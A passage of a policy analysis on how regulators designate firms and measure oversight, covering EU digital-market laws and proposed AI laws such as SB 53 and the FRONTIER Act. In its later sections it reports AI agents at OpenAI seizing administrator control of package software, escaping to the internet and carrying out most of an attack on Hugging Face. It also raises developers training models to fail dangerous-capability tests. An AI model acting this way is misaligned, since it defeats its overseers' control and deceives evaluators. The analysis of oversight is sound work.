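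The design of the screen may have mattered too. In late 2024 Apple removed a "Not Now" button and made users scroll through the whole list before choosing. The estimated effect on Apple devices rose from 59% in the tenth month to 98% in the thirteenth. The timing is consistent with the redesign contributing to the rise, but no comparison isolates its effect.

Android's smaller effect partly reflects how few people saw the screen. In a survey cited by Akesson and colleagues, 36% of smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year. If only those people saw the screen, an overall rise of 12% means a rise of about 33% among them. If Samsung phones, about half of Android phones, never showed it, the rise among those who saw it is 68%. Both estimates are probably too high, because the 12% covers a period more than a year after the start, when more people would have bought new phones.

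Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the study's seven authors. The regression also appears to give Malta as much weight as Germany, so the EU's total number of users may not have risen by 113%. Still, the comparison is much better evidence than Mozilla's own publicity. *Browser choice?*, published by Mozilla, reports that daily users grew by 99% in Germany and 111% in France, but attributes part of the growth to new features, which users elsewhere presumably received too.

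Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* counts how often people picked Firefox on a choice screen. Firefox had an average of 4.8 million daily mobile users in the EU over the study period. If the estimated long-run increase of 26% across all phones applied to them, the screens would have added about a million daily users. Many of the six million selections must then have come from people who already used Firefox or who did not go on to use it every day.

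The DMA's effect is very small when measured by the leading companies' market share. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, used data on page views in the EU and other high-income countries. Google's share of searches had followed different trends in the two groups before the DMA, so he could not use a simple difference-in-differences comparison. He instead used matrix completion, which estimates what would have happened without the DMA from patterns shared across countries and months. He found that the DMA lowered Google's share of searches by about 0.56 percentage points, from a level above 95%, and the share of its browser, Chrome, by about 1.8 points.

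These results are compatible, because a small browser that grows from 1% of the market to 2% doubles its use while its competitors lose only one point in total. Vasquez Duque's data also end in early 2025, before much of the growth on Apple devices. Chrome's share is an awkward measure of success, because Chrome loses its privileged position on Android but can gain users from Safari on iPhones.

The DMA is meant to make it easier for competitors to enter markets, and by that standard a doubling of Firefox's use on Apple devices is real progress. But the DMA has so far done little to reduce the power of the companies it designates. Vasquez Duque points out that Google lost more than ten percentage points of market share in Russia and Turkey, where regulators challenged the agreements that made it the default search engine. Those countries also had a strong local competitor, Yandex, so the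 remedy alone doesn't explain the larger effect.

### Google's results page and Amazon's rankings

The DMA forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. On 6 March 2024, Google removed its flight-booking box from search results in the EU and added sections that link to airlines and flight comparison sites. *Who benefits from Google's SERP?* (Calzada, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared web traffic in France, Germany, Italy and Spain with traffic in the United Kingdom and the United States. One of the four researchers works at the European Commission's research centre.

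On desktop computers, unpaid search traffic rose by about 21% at comparison sites and 7% at airlines. The smaller comparison sites gained, while the three largest in each country showed no significant change. Among airlines, low-cost carriers gained the most. But the airlines' total traffic did not change detectably, so the new links may mostly have brought them visitors who would have arrived another way.

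The redesign of Google's results page may explain only part of the 21% gain at comparison sites. Visits from people who typed in a site's address or used a bookmark also rose, by about 10%, and the redesign should not affect those visits directly. Some of these people may have found the site through Google first and then come back. But European demand for such sites may also have grown faster than demand in Britain and America.

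Travellers saw little reduction in fares. Calzada and colleagues compared fares for flights from the EU to Britain with fares in the opposite direction, assuming that people mostly search from the country they leave. Fares one week before departure fell by about 3%, but fares a month ahead and the average weighted by bookings did not change. Most of the data come from routes between Britain and Spain, where seasonal demand can differ by direction.

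From January 2024, desktop users in the EU could no longer click on the map in their Google search results to open Google Maps, and Google did not give competitors an equivalent link. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (Pape and Rossi, 2026) compared 25 EU countries with 27 others and found that searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21%. Total visits to Google Maps did not change significantly, and no competing map service gained in a way that held up across specifications. An official counting compliance measures would record the removed link as a success, although users had to take an extra step to reach the service they already used and competitors gained almost nothing.

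Changes that a company makes worldwide are harder to attribute to designation. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) uses more than eight million search results from 22 Amazon sites. Before the EU designated Amazon in September 2023, Amazon's own products ranked about 30 places higher than comparable ones. Soon afterwards the advantage fell to 20 places, while other major brands' positions stayed the same.

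The timing suggests that designation contributed to the change. But the change also appeared outside Europe, so Waldfogel does not treat it as a targeted response to regulators in the EU and the United States. Amazon may have made the change worldwide because one ranking system was cheaper than two, or it may have done so for commercial reasons. In either case, comparing EU and non-EU sites would show no effect, even if the DMA had caused the entire change.

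Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn (2026), in *Remedies for Self-Preferencing*, examined the DMA changes and a 2017 EU order against Google. They found clear changes to the layout and labels of the results page, but only a modest effect on clicks in their simulation. The studies of flights and maps suggest why such results vary. Smaller flight sites gained when Google gave them a visible place on the page, whereas removing a shortcut led people to look for the same Google service.

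### The Commission's review of its own law

In April 2026 the European Commission concluded that the DMA was working (*Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose*, 2026) and proposed no amendments. The evidence is in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which draws on company data, compliance reports, consultations and outside studies. The Commission enforces the Act, so it was judging its own work, much as the FSB did with the banking reforms.

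Its best outcome measure concerns personal data. Gatekeepers now need a user's consent before they combine data from different services. At some of them, more than 45% of users refuse, and in some situations up to 90% do. Without the consent requirement, the companies could have combined many of these users' data by default, so the refusal rate is a reasonable guide to the requirement's effect. However, the wording of a consent screen can influence users in either direction, and the Commission has set no target for refusals.

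Other figures in the review are closer to outputs. Between May and December 2025, Apple received 102 requests to make its devices work with other companies' products, and it reported solutions for 22 requests. Two new messaging services can exchange messages with WhatsApp. Google offered competing search engines a licence to data on what people search for and click on, but the Commission found no meaningful uptake, which shows that an output can fail to produce results.

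Enforcement directly made it easier to install rival app stores on iPhones. Epic Games reported that 65% of iPhone users who began installing its app store gave up partway. That share fell to 25% after Apple, which was under investigation, simplified the process in July 2025. The figures come from a company in a long dispute with Apple, and they do not measure how many people try to install another store.

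The European Commission's annual report for 2025 lists two decisions with fines (European Commission, *Commission publishes 2025 report on the Digital Markets Act implementation*, 2026). *Playing Favourites?* (2026), by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, mentions a later fine against Google over the design of its results page. The number of fines is an ambiguous measure of success. Many fines may mean that the regulator is determined or that disobedience is widespread, while a year without any may mean that every company complied or that nobody checked.

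### Costs and delayed features

The gatekeepers told the Commission that opening their systems is expensive and can weaken security and privacy, and that regulators overestimate the demand for access. Smaller companies and civil society groups replied that access had created opportunities for competitors, and many wanted stricter enforcement. The messaging result partly supports both sides, since two services connected to WhatsApp but several others that had expressed interest had not.

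Product delays are a drawback of oversight that users can see. In June 2024 Apple said that, because of the DMA, it would hold back its new AI features and a tool for controlling an iPhone from a Mac in the EU. The AI features reached European iPhones the following spring. Google's AI summaries of search results arrived in the EU in March 2025, about ten months after their American launch. These delays are easy to measure but hard to attribute to the DMA, because other EU laws also apply and a company that wants the rules changed has a reason to make the delay visible.

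Trade associations also reported that some retailers had lost 40% to 50% of their unpaid search traffic and that small hotels had lost 20% to 30% of their web traffic or direct sales. These figures come from affected businesses and have no comparison group. Airlines made similar complaints, but Calzada and colleagues found that the airlines' search traffic had risen relative to traffic in Britain and America. Researchers should test the hotels' and retailers' claims in the same way before anyone attributes the losses to the DMA.

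The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, agrees with critics who say that the Commission assessed only the benefits. AEI's *The EU’s Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting* describes large costs to gatekeepers and the wider economy. The criticism is slightly overstated, because the staff paper does report complaints about cost and lost traffic. But the staff paper doesn't estimate the costs, and without an estimate nobody can judge whether the benefits were worth them.

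### Exposure to harm on very large platforms

The main outcome for the DSA is how often people come across illegal goods, incitement, or material that harms children. The largest platforms must assess their risks, hire independent auditors, and give researchers access to data. The companies published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024.

An auditor can establish that a platform has a risk assessment and followed its own procedures, but that doesn't show whether users see less harmful material. The number of posts a platform removes doesn't show this either. If removals double, the platform may have become better at finding harmful posts, or users may have uploaded twice as many.

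Researchers can measure exposure by sampling what people see. Suppose they find illegal content in 30 of 10,000 randomly chosen views on a platform, and in 20 of 10,000 a year later. Measured exposure has fallen by a third, regardless of how many posts the platform removed, although counts this small could differ by chance. Repeating the exercise outside the EU would help show whether the DSA was responsible.

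Outsiders need the platforms' data to measure whether oversight works. Researchers gained a formal route to non-public data only in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Such a fine may eventually do more to improve measurement than to make platforms safer.

The EU's Digital Services Act has changed at least one company's conduct. In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos, without first assessing the risk of addiction. The European Commission opened a case, and that August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. This is good evidence of changed conduct, because the withdrawal followed within months and applied to a specific feature. We don't know how much harm the withdrawal prevented, because the scheme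 ended before it could spread.

### British designations

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave strategic market status to Google in general search on 10 October 2025, and to Apple and Google in mobile platforms on 22 October. These designations don't require the firms to change their conduct immediately. The authority has to impose specific requirements afterwards, so October 2025 is too early a starting date for a study of the designations' effects.

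By late 2026 even the earliest possible requirement would have been in force for little more than a year. The Firefox estimates show how misleading results from such a short period can be. British rules also affect research on the EU. Calzada and colleagues could use Britain as a comparison because their data end before the British designations, but later studies that do the same may be comparing one regulated market with another.

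### Cloud outages as a first test of supplier oversight

In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors published the first list of critical technology suppliers under DORA. The 19 suppliers on it include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Each has a lead overseer, which can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A supplier may decline a recommendation if it explains why, so the number of recommendations is a poor measure of how many weaknesses the supplier has fixed.

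About a year later, two suppliers on the list had outages. UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*, citing Channel NewsAsia, reports that a Google Cloud failure disrupted several European financial companies for some hours in October 2026, and that Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November. The supervisors had therefore picked firms whose failures affect many customers at once, though this was not a difficult choice, as Google and Microsoft are two of the largest cloud companies in the world.

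The outages show that designation didn't prevent every serious failure, though nobody had claimed it would. They are very weak evidence about whether it made failures rarer. Suppose the listed suppliers would have averaged four major outages a year without oversight. They would still have had two or fewer in about 24% of years by chance. If oversight had halved the average, that would happen in about 68% of years. Two outages in one year would therefore be some evidence that oversight helped, but not conclusive evidence.

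The effect on banks' customers is a better outcome measure than the number of outages. A bank that can switch to another supplier within ten minutes may suffer hardly any harm from a 24-hour failure. DORA requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, which gives supervisors records of how long services were down and how many customers were affected. The reporting duty began in January 2025, before the first designations, so supervisors have a short baseline.

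These records would still mix the effect of designation with the effect of banks' own improvements, because the same law requires banks to test and improve their systems. To separate the two, supervisors could compare how often designated and undesignated suppliers fail, and then examine how well banks cope when a supplier fails. According to UA.News, Giuseppe Siani of the Bank of Italy said that regulators were no longer focusing only on risk assessment and were paying more attention to the resilience of systems. Officials at the same meeting expected AI companies to join the list eventually.

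The UK's rules for critical suppliers took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any, even after an Amazon Web Services outage disrupted Lloyds and other British banks in October 2025. The delay could help researchers measure the effect of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) by comparing EU banks with British ones, which use many of the same cloud companies. But if a supplier fixes a weakness for all its customers because EU overseers asked it to, British banks benefit too, and the comparison will understate DORA's effect.

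## Which AI developers current and proposed laws single out

People call an AI company systemically important for different reasons. It might go bankrupt and put its lenders and suppliers in financial trouble. Its service might stop working while banks depend on it. Someone might use one of its models to kill many people, or the company might lose control of a model. A company can pose one of these threats without the others, so a criterion that identifies companies posing one threat may be useless for identifying those that pose another.

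### Collapse, dependence and catastrophe

An AI developer's bankruptcy is the threat most like those in banking. CNA reports that in September 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether the industry was becoming a "too-big-to-fail AI ecosystem". He meant the whole network of firms and contracts behind the data-centre boom. If a developer has promised to rent $100 billion of computing over five years, and data-centre owners have borrowed against that promise, the developer's failure may cause the owners to default too, even if its models never harmed anyone.

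An authority would find such companies by looking at their debts, their long-term commitments and the lenders exposed to them. None of the AI laws and bills below uses these criteria. FSOC also can't designate an AI developer, because it can designate a nonbank only if financial activities account for at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets.

DORA, an EU regime, addresses financial firms' dependence on technology suppliers. None of the 19 suppliers on its list is purely an AI company like OpenAI or Anthropic. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. He gave no timetable, but Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than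 later". Banks and insurers have mostly tried to avoid designation, but AI developers may want this one because it could reassure customers and because the overseers' recommendations are not binding.

DORA's criteria fit the threat of dependence well, but they don't cover a model's capabilities, so a developer with a very dangerous model and no banks among its customers would never qualify.

The frontier AI laws address catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

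### Compute lines in the EU and the US states

Lawmakers start from training compute because no simple test shows how much harm a model could do. Compute usually rises with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training. The usual US threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 7,900 years to reach it, and 100,000 such chips would need about a month.

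The EU's AI Act designates models and places duties on their providers. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, much as gatekeepers can under the Digital Markets Act.

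The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold by applying the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has wide reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This criterion relates more to how much businesses depend on a model than to whether it could cause a catastrophe. Providers of designated models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

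SB 53 classifies developers by the computation used to train their models and by their revenue. A developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state. The rules were meant to spare smaller providers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

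Using revenue from the previous calendar year identifies large developers late in an industry that grows this fast. A developer whose revenue rises from $400 million one year to $4 billion the next does not count as large until the second year is over.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, these audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

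CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that the more modest ones, which mirror industry practice, became law. Designated developers were therefore already doing much of what these laws require, so the laws may do little to change how those companies behave, even if they pick the right ones.

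### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

In the summer of 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, a federal bill written with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill sorts developers of models above 10²⁶ operations into tiers. It totals each company's revenue and AI development spending, including its affiliates', over the preceding 36 months.

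| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties, on top of those of lower tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | A public report with each new model, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A public safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
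| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), with a report at least every six months |

The IVO would go further than the Illinois auditors, because it would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because tests of a model don't show how many deaths a given benefit is worth.

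A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would publish a list of registered large developers and review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. Spending on security and evaluation counts towards the thresholds, so a developer with enough revenue and $990 million of other AI spending would enter the large tier by spending $10 million on safety tests. Safety spending is small enough that this would rarely matter, but the bill could easily exclude it.

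The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the company's size. An IVO would have to refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. But only very large developers would have an IVO. At a smaller company, the government would have to rely mostly on the company's own reports and on members of the public to learn of such a risk.

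The bill may change substantially before any vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report from that month that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only less strict state laws, whereas the July text aims to displace SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The roundup mentions no change to the tiers. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

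### Proposals from Anthropic and Bridgewater

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the same thresholds. A year earlier, the company's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a lower revenue threshold of about $100 million. Under the 2026 framework, covered developers would publish a risk report every six months, engage an outside evaluator and report incidents within 15 days. The framework would cover Anthropic itself, which says that a capability-based threshold may make sense later.

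In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) cites the framework when describing who would be covered, so the draft's thresholds could be different.

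The draft would let the government stop a model only by asking a federal judge, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act directly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But if the draft keeps the framework's thresholds, it would cover some developers that the FRONTIER Act treats lightly.

Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, told The Information that a company controlling more than 5% of computing capacity in the United States or the world could count as systemically important, as big banks do, according to Yang Chen's *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, a report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. He would also consider capping how much capacity one company may hold, as some financial markets limit positions. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI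 “Token Tax” to Fund Citizen Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Bridgewater has discussed its ideas with policymakers from both parties. The firm also wants regulators to interview staff at AI laboratories regularly about safety.

A company with a large share of the world's computing can train bigger models and run many copies of them, so the measure is somewhat related to the risk of catastrophe. It is more closely related to dependence, because a failure at a company with that much capacity could cut off many customers. But "control" could mean owning capacity or renting it. A cloud company may own 8% of capacity and rent all of it out, while a developer may own none and rent 6%. Counting only owners would miss a developer that trains a dangerous model on rented capacity.

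Like the Basel score, a company's share of the total stays the same when all companies grow at the same rate. At most 19 companies can each hold more than 5% of the total, so a 5% threshold would keep the list short. But a company with 4% of a much larger total could do more harm than any company on today's list.

### Four invented developers

Suppose A, B and C have each earned and spent money at a steady rate for the last 36 months and offer their models in the EU, California and New York. D offers its model in the same places but has used less compute and could be any size.

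| Developer (36-month totals) | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** $40 million revenue, $4.5 billion spending, 2×10²⁶ operations | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Covered |
| **B:** $300 million revenue, $2 billion spending, 2×10²⁶ operations | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer | Large | Not covered |
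| **C:** $6 billion revenue, $12 billion spending, 2×10²⁶ operations | Presumed systemic risk | Large | Very large | Covered |
| **D:** 5×10²⁵ operations | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on its revenue and spending |

Each of the two federal proposals covers only one of A and B. A spends $1.5 billion a year, more than twice as much as B, and has the same compute behind its model. But the FRONTIER Act requires both high revenue and high spending, and A has earned only $40 million, so it does not face the framework, audit and registration requirements that B does. Anthropic's proposal requires only one of the two, and A qualifies through its spending. B earns $100 million a year and spends about $670 million, which are both below that proposal's thresholds.

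A company like A could be a research laboratory funded by investors, with little revenue yet. Its model could be as dangerous as C's. A could afford to comply with the law, since a $5 million audit would be about 0.3% of its annual spending. The usual reason for exempting companies with low revenue, that they can't afford to comply, therefore doesn't apply to it.

Requiring both also gives A a reason to delay sales of its model. A would enter the large tier if it sold just over $10 million more and kept its spending the same. By delaying sales, it could stay out of that tier and keep using a powerful model internally, where outsiders see less of what the model does.

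Replacing "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act would move A into the large tier. But because the bill counts all revenue, a carmaker with $50 billion in sales that had spent $200 million on one frontier model would also become a very large frontier developer. Anthropic avoids this by counting only revenue from AI. A simpler solution would be to drop the revenue test and keep the spending test.

The 36-month totals are harder to manipulate than the year-end figures in the Basel score, because a developer can't undo three years of spending. A bank can lower its year-end figures by shrinking its derivatives for one day in December. But a new developer can take years to reach a threshold based on 36-month totals. If C had started from nothing and spent at its present rate, it would have needed about two and a half years to enter the very large tier, and could have trained several generations of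 models by then.

### Designating the company or the model

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for designating companies. They point out that a system's risks depend not only on the trained model but also on its scaffolding (the tools and software around the model) and the computing power used to run it. AI development also moves so fast that criteria based on a model's characteristics may soon be out of date. A regulator could have the power to update them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that to be difficult. They would instead regulate the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems.

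The case for designating models is that a model's danger does not depend on who owns it. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal takes this approach and would require testing before release for any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A, B and C would have to take part, but D would not. By contrast, a threshold based on company size exempts a small team with an unusually efficient method and can burden a rich company whose models are ordinary.

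The main difficulty for a compute threshold is that training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Within eight months, another developer could match A's model with less than 10²⁶ operations, and within about two years and nine months, with less than 10²⁵. D could match it after about 15 months without using more compute than it does now, and would still be outside SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act.

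This is a reason to lower the threshold over time, but the FRONTIER Act would not let the Under Secretary do so. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Congress would have to approve any new definition. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

There is also an argument for raising the threshold. As chips get cheaper, many companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, and supervisors would have little time for each company on a list of hundreds. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on whether a model becomes less dangerous as newer ones overtake it. If defenders learn to cope with whatever last year's models could do, only the newest models need close oversight. That is plausible for software flaws, which companies can fix, but much less plausible for help with a biological weapon, which remains dangerous however old the model is.

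Another gap is that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the compute used for fine-tuning and later rounds of training, but not the compute used to run the finished model. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of attempts. One user runs it once and has a 5% chance of success. A second user runs it 100 times, tests each result, and has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The training compute is the same in both cases, although the second user has a far more dangerous tool.

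Rules that take effect on release also miss models that a company uses only internally. The EU's Act applies mainly to models on the market. Developers in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier would have to report on a model only when they release it, apart from reporting incidents. Large developers would also have to describe the risks of internal use, normally every three months. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is strongest for internal use, because the company is responsible for protection against theft, internal controls and decisions about unreleased models.

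A law doesn't have to regulate the same thing it uses to select companies. It can use compute to identify a developer and then regulate everything the developer does, which is roughly how SB 53 works for large developers. For a law about catastrophic risk, training compute seems the most useful single criterion, although it is crude and needs regular revision. Spending on AI development is a good supplement, since a company has to spend the money before it has the model. Revenue mainly measures how much a company sells, so it suits a law about dependence on a company better than one about catastrophe.

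None of these criteria measures how careful a company is, and two developers with the same compute and spending can have very different security. Like the Basel score, the criteria select companies by how much harm they could cause. The duties that come with designation are meant to make that harm less likely.

### Capability beyond the designated companies

When designated banks gave up lending, other banks took on some of it. AI capability can spread even if designated developers keep all their customers, because other companies learn to build similar models. The best open models, whose weights anyone can download, have generally trailed the best closed ones by months. The developers of these open models may be below the size thresholds or in countries where US and EU authorities have little power over them.

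Undesignated developers can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. This can take much less compute than training from scratch. Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train one. Anthropic therefore wants designated developers to protect their whole development environment and to report attempts to extract their models' abilities.

According to Yang, Jensen would hold every model that enters the US market to regulatory standards, wherever it comes from. The authorities could enforce this against a foreign company that sells access over the internet by blocking the service or fining its American customers. The standards would do little about model weights that people have already downloaded, because users can run them on private hardware and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw them.

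If designated developers stop nine in ten attempts to misuse a new capability, and an open model without effective safeguards offers the same capability eight months later, oversight has delayed most of the misuse by eight months. Software companies can use that time to find and fix the flaws that the new models reveal. Vaccines and disease surveillance take years to build, so the same delay helps less against a biological attack unless governments started early. Anthropic therefore pairs its rules for developers with public spending on defences that would work "wherever the capability originates".

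## What data would show whether oversight of AI developers works

California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the federal proposals are still bills, so nobody can yet study designated AI developers the way economists have studied designated banks. But later studies will need figures from these first years, which regulators may not be able to reconstruct afterwards. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), treats SB 53 largely as a way to produce evidence. The law starts by making developers disclose what they know, because lawmakers could entrench rules that don't work if they act too soon, or leave the public exposed if they wait.

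Each of the four links between designation and a lower threat needs its own indicator.

| Link | Indicator | Who collects it, and how often | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Designated developers' share of the models that pass a dangerous-capability test | A government testing institute, every quarter | Making a model fail on purpose, leaving out internal models |
| Delivery | Auditors' days on site, share of their data requests that the developer grants | The auditor, in every report | Filling the days with presentations, narrowing the scope |
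| Conduct | Time until an outsider confirms a fix, share of faults that recur | The regulator, every quarter | Splitting up findings or downgrading them |
| Threat | Success rate of outside attackers with a fixed budget | Independent testers, twice a year | Preparing for a known test |
| Threat | Incidents and near misses, in total and per million agent-hours or per training run | The regulator, every quarter, from developers' logs | Looking less hard, running many harmless agents |

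### Models that stay in the laboratory

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024) recommend using training compute only as a first filter for models that need closer scrutiny, and consider a model's capabilities a better guide to risk. A testing institute could check the filter by giving every strong model the same dangerous tasks each quarter and recording who made the models that succeed. Coverage is the share of those models made by designated developers. If ten models succeed and designated developers made eight, coverage is 80%. If 30 succeed a year later and designated developers made 12, coverage has fallen to 40%, even if every designated developer has behaved perfectly. The institute should also record how many months pass between the first success by a designated developer and the first by an undesignated one, because that is roughly how long oversight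 can delay misuse.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could run such a series, but it relies on developers for access. The series would also have to include internal models, because a count of released models would have missed the main one used in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack.

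A developer that fears designation would want its model to fail these tasks and could train it to refuse them. The institute therefore needs to test a version without such refusals.

### What auditors get to see

Supervisory hours showed whether bank regulators delivered extra oversight, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides a first set of comparable figures for an AI developer. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, at most 18 person-days in all, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

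The investigation was originally planned for two days. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and by the third visit they had nearly all the relevant transcripts. METR says the extra visits led it to significantly expand and revise its report. The number of days an auditor has and the way a developer selects the data can therefore change what the auditor finds.

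The investigation's scope was still narrow. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies would. METR also admits that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. Bank examiners don't have this problem because they have a legal right to enter. METR has suggested that a full investigation of such an incident, including how the behaviour arose in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

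AI tools also make counts of auditors' hours harder to interpret. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents read most of them, using free computing credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000. METR warns that these agents were much less reliable than human researchers. The investigators therefore covered more material than eighteen person-days would suggest, but probably understood it less well.

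Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO would have a right to a very large developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It would have to describe in each report what it examined and any limits on its access. The bill doesn't require the IVO to report the hours it spent or the number of requests that the developer refused or delayed, but both would be easy to add. GAO would report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand, which would show whether more companies had been designated than IVOs could examine.

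### Fixes that hold

The same bill would give a very large developer 14 days to tell its IVO how it will correct the weaknesses found in an assessment. The IVO would then have seven days to judge the plan, and the developer would have to report to the government within 30 days of receiving the assessment. Data on these deadlines would show only how fast a developer can write a plan. The government could order an extra assessment to check whether the developer carried out the plan, and a regulator should measure the time taken to fix a weakness up to the date an outsider confirms the fix.

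The figures also have to include findings that are still open. If a developer fixes eight of ten findings in ten days each and leaves two open for a year, the average time for completed fixes is ten days. Publishing the share still open after 90 days, here 20%, would show the delay.

Even a quick and genuine fix may not prevent a similar failure. On 5 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, the software that supplied them with program packages. The company took the compromised system offline the same day, blocked the known weaknesses by 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same software. A fix within two days would look excellent in a regulator's statistics, so it is worth recording separately how often similar failures recur within, say, six months.

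The number of findings is a poor measure of danger, partly because the bill would give IVOs a reason to list too many. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A cautious IVO will therefore list every weakness it can think of. This raises the total and, because trivial findings close quickly, lowers the average time to fix, even though the developer's conduct hasn't changed. Grading findings on a severity scale set by the regulator would limit this problem.

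### Attacks with a fixed budget

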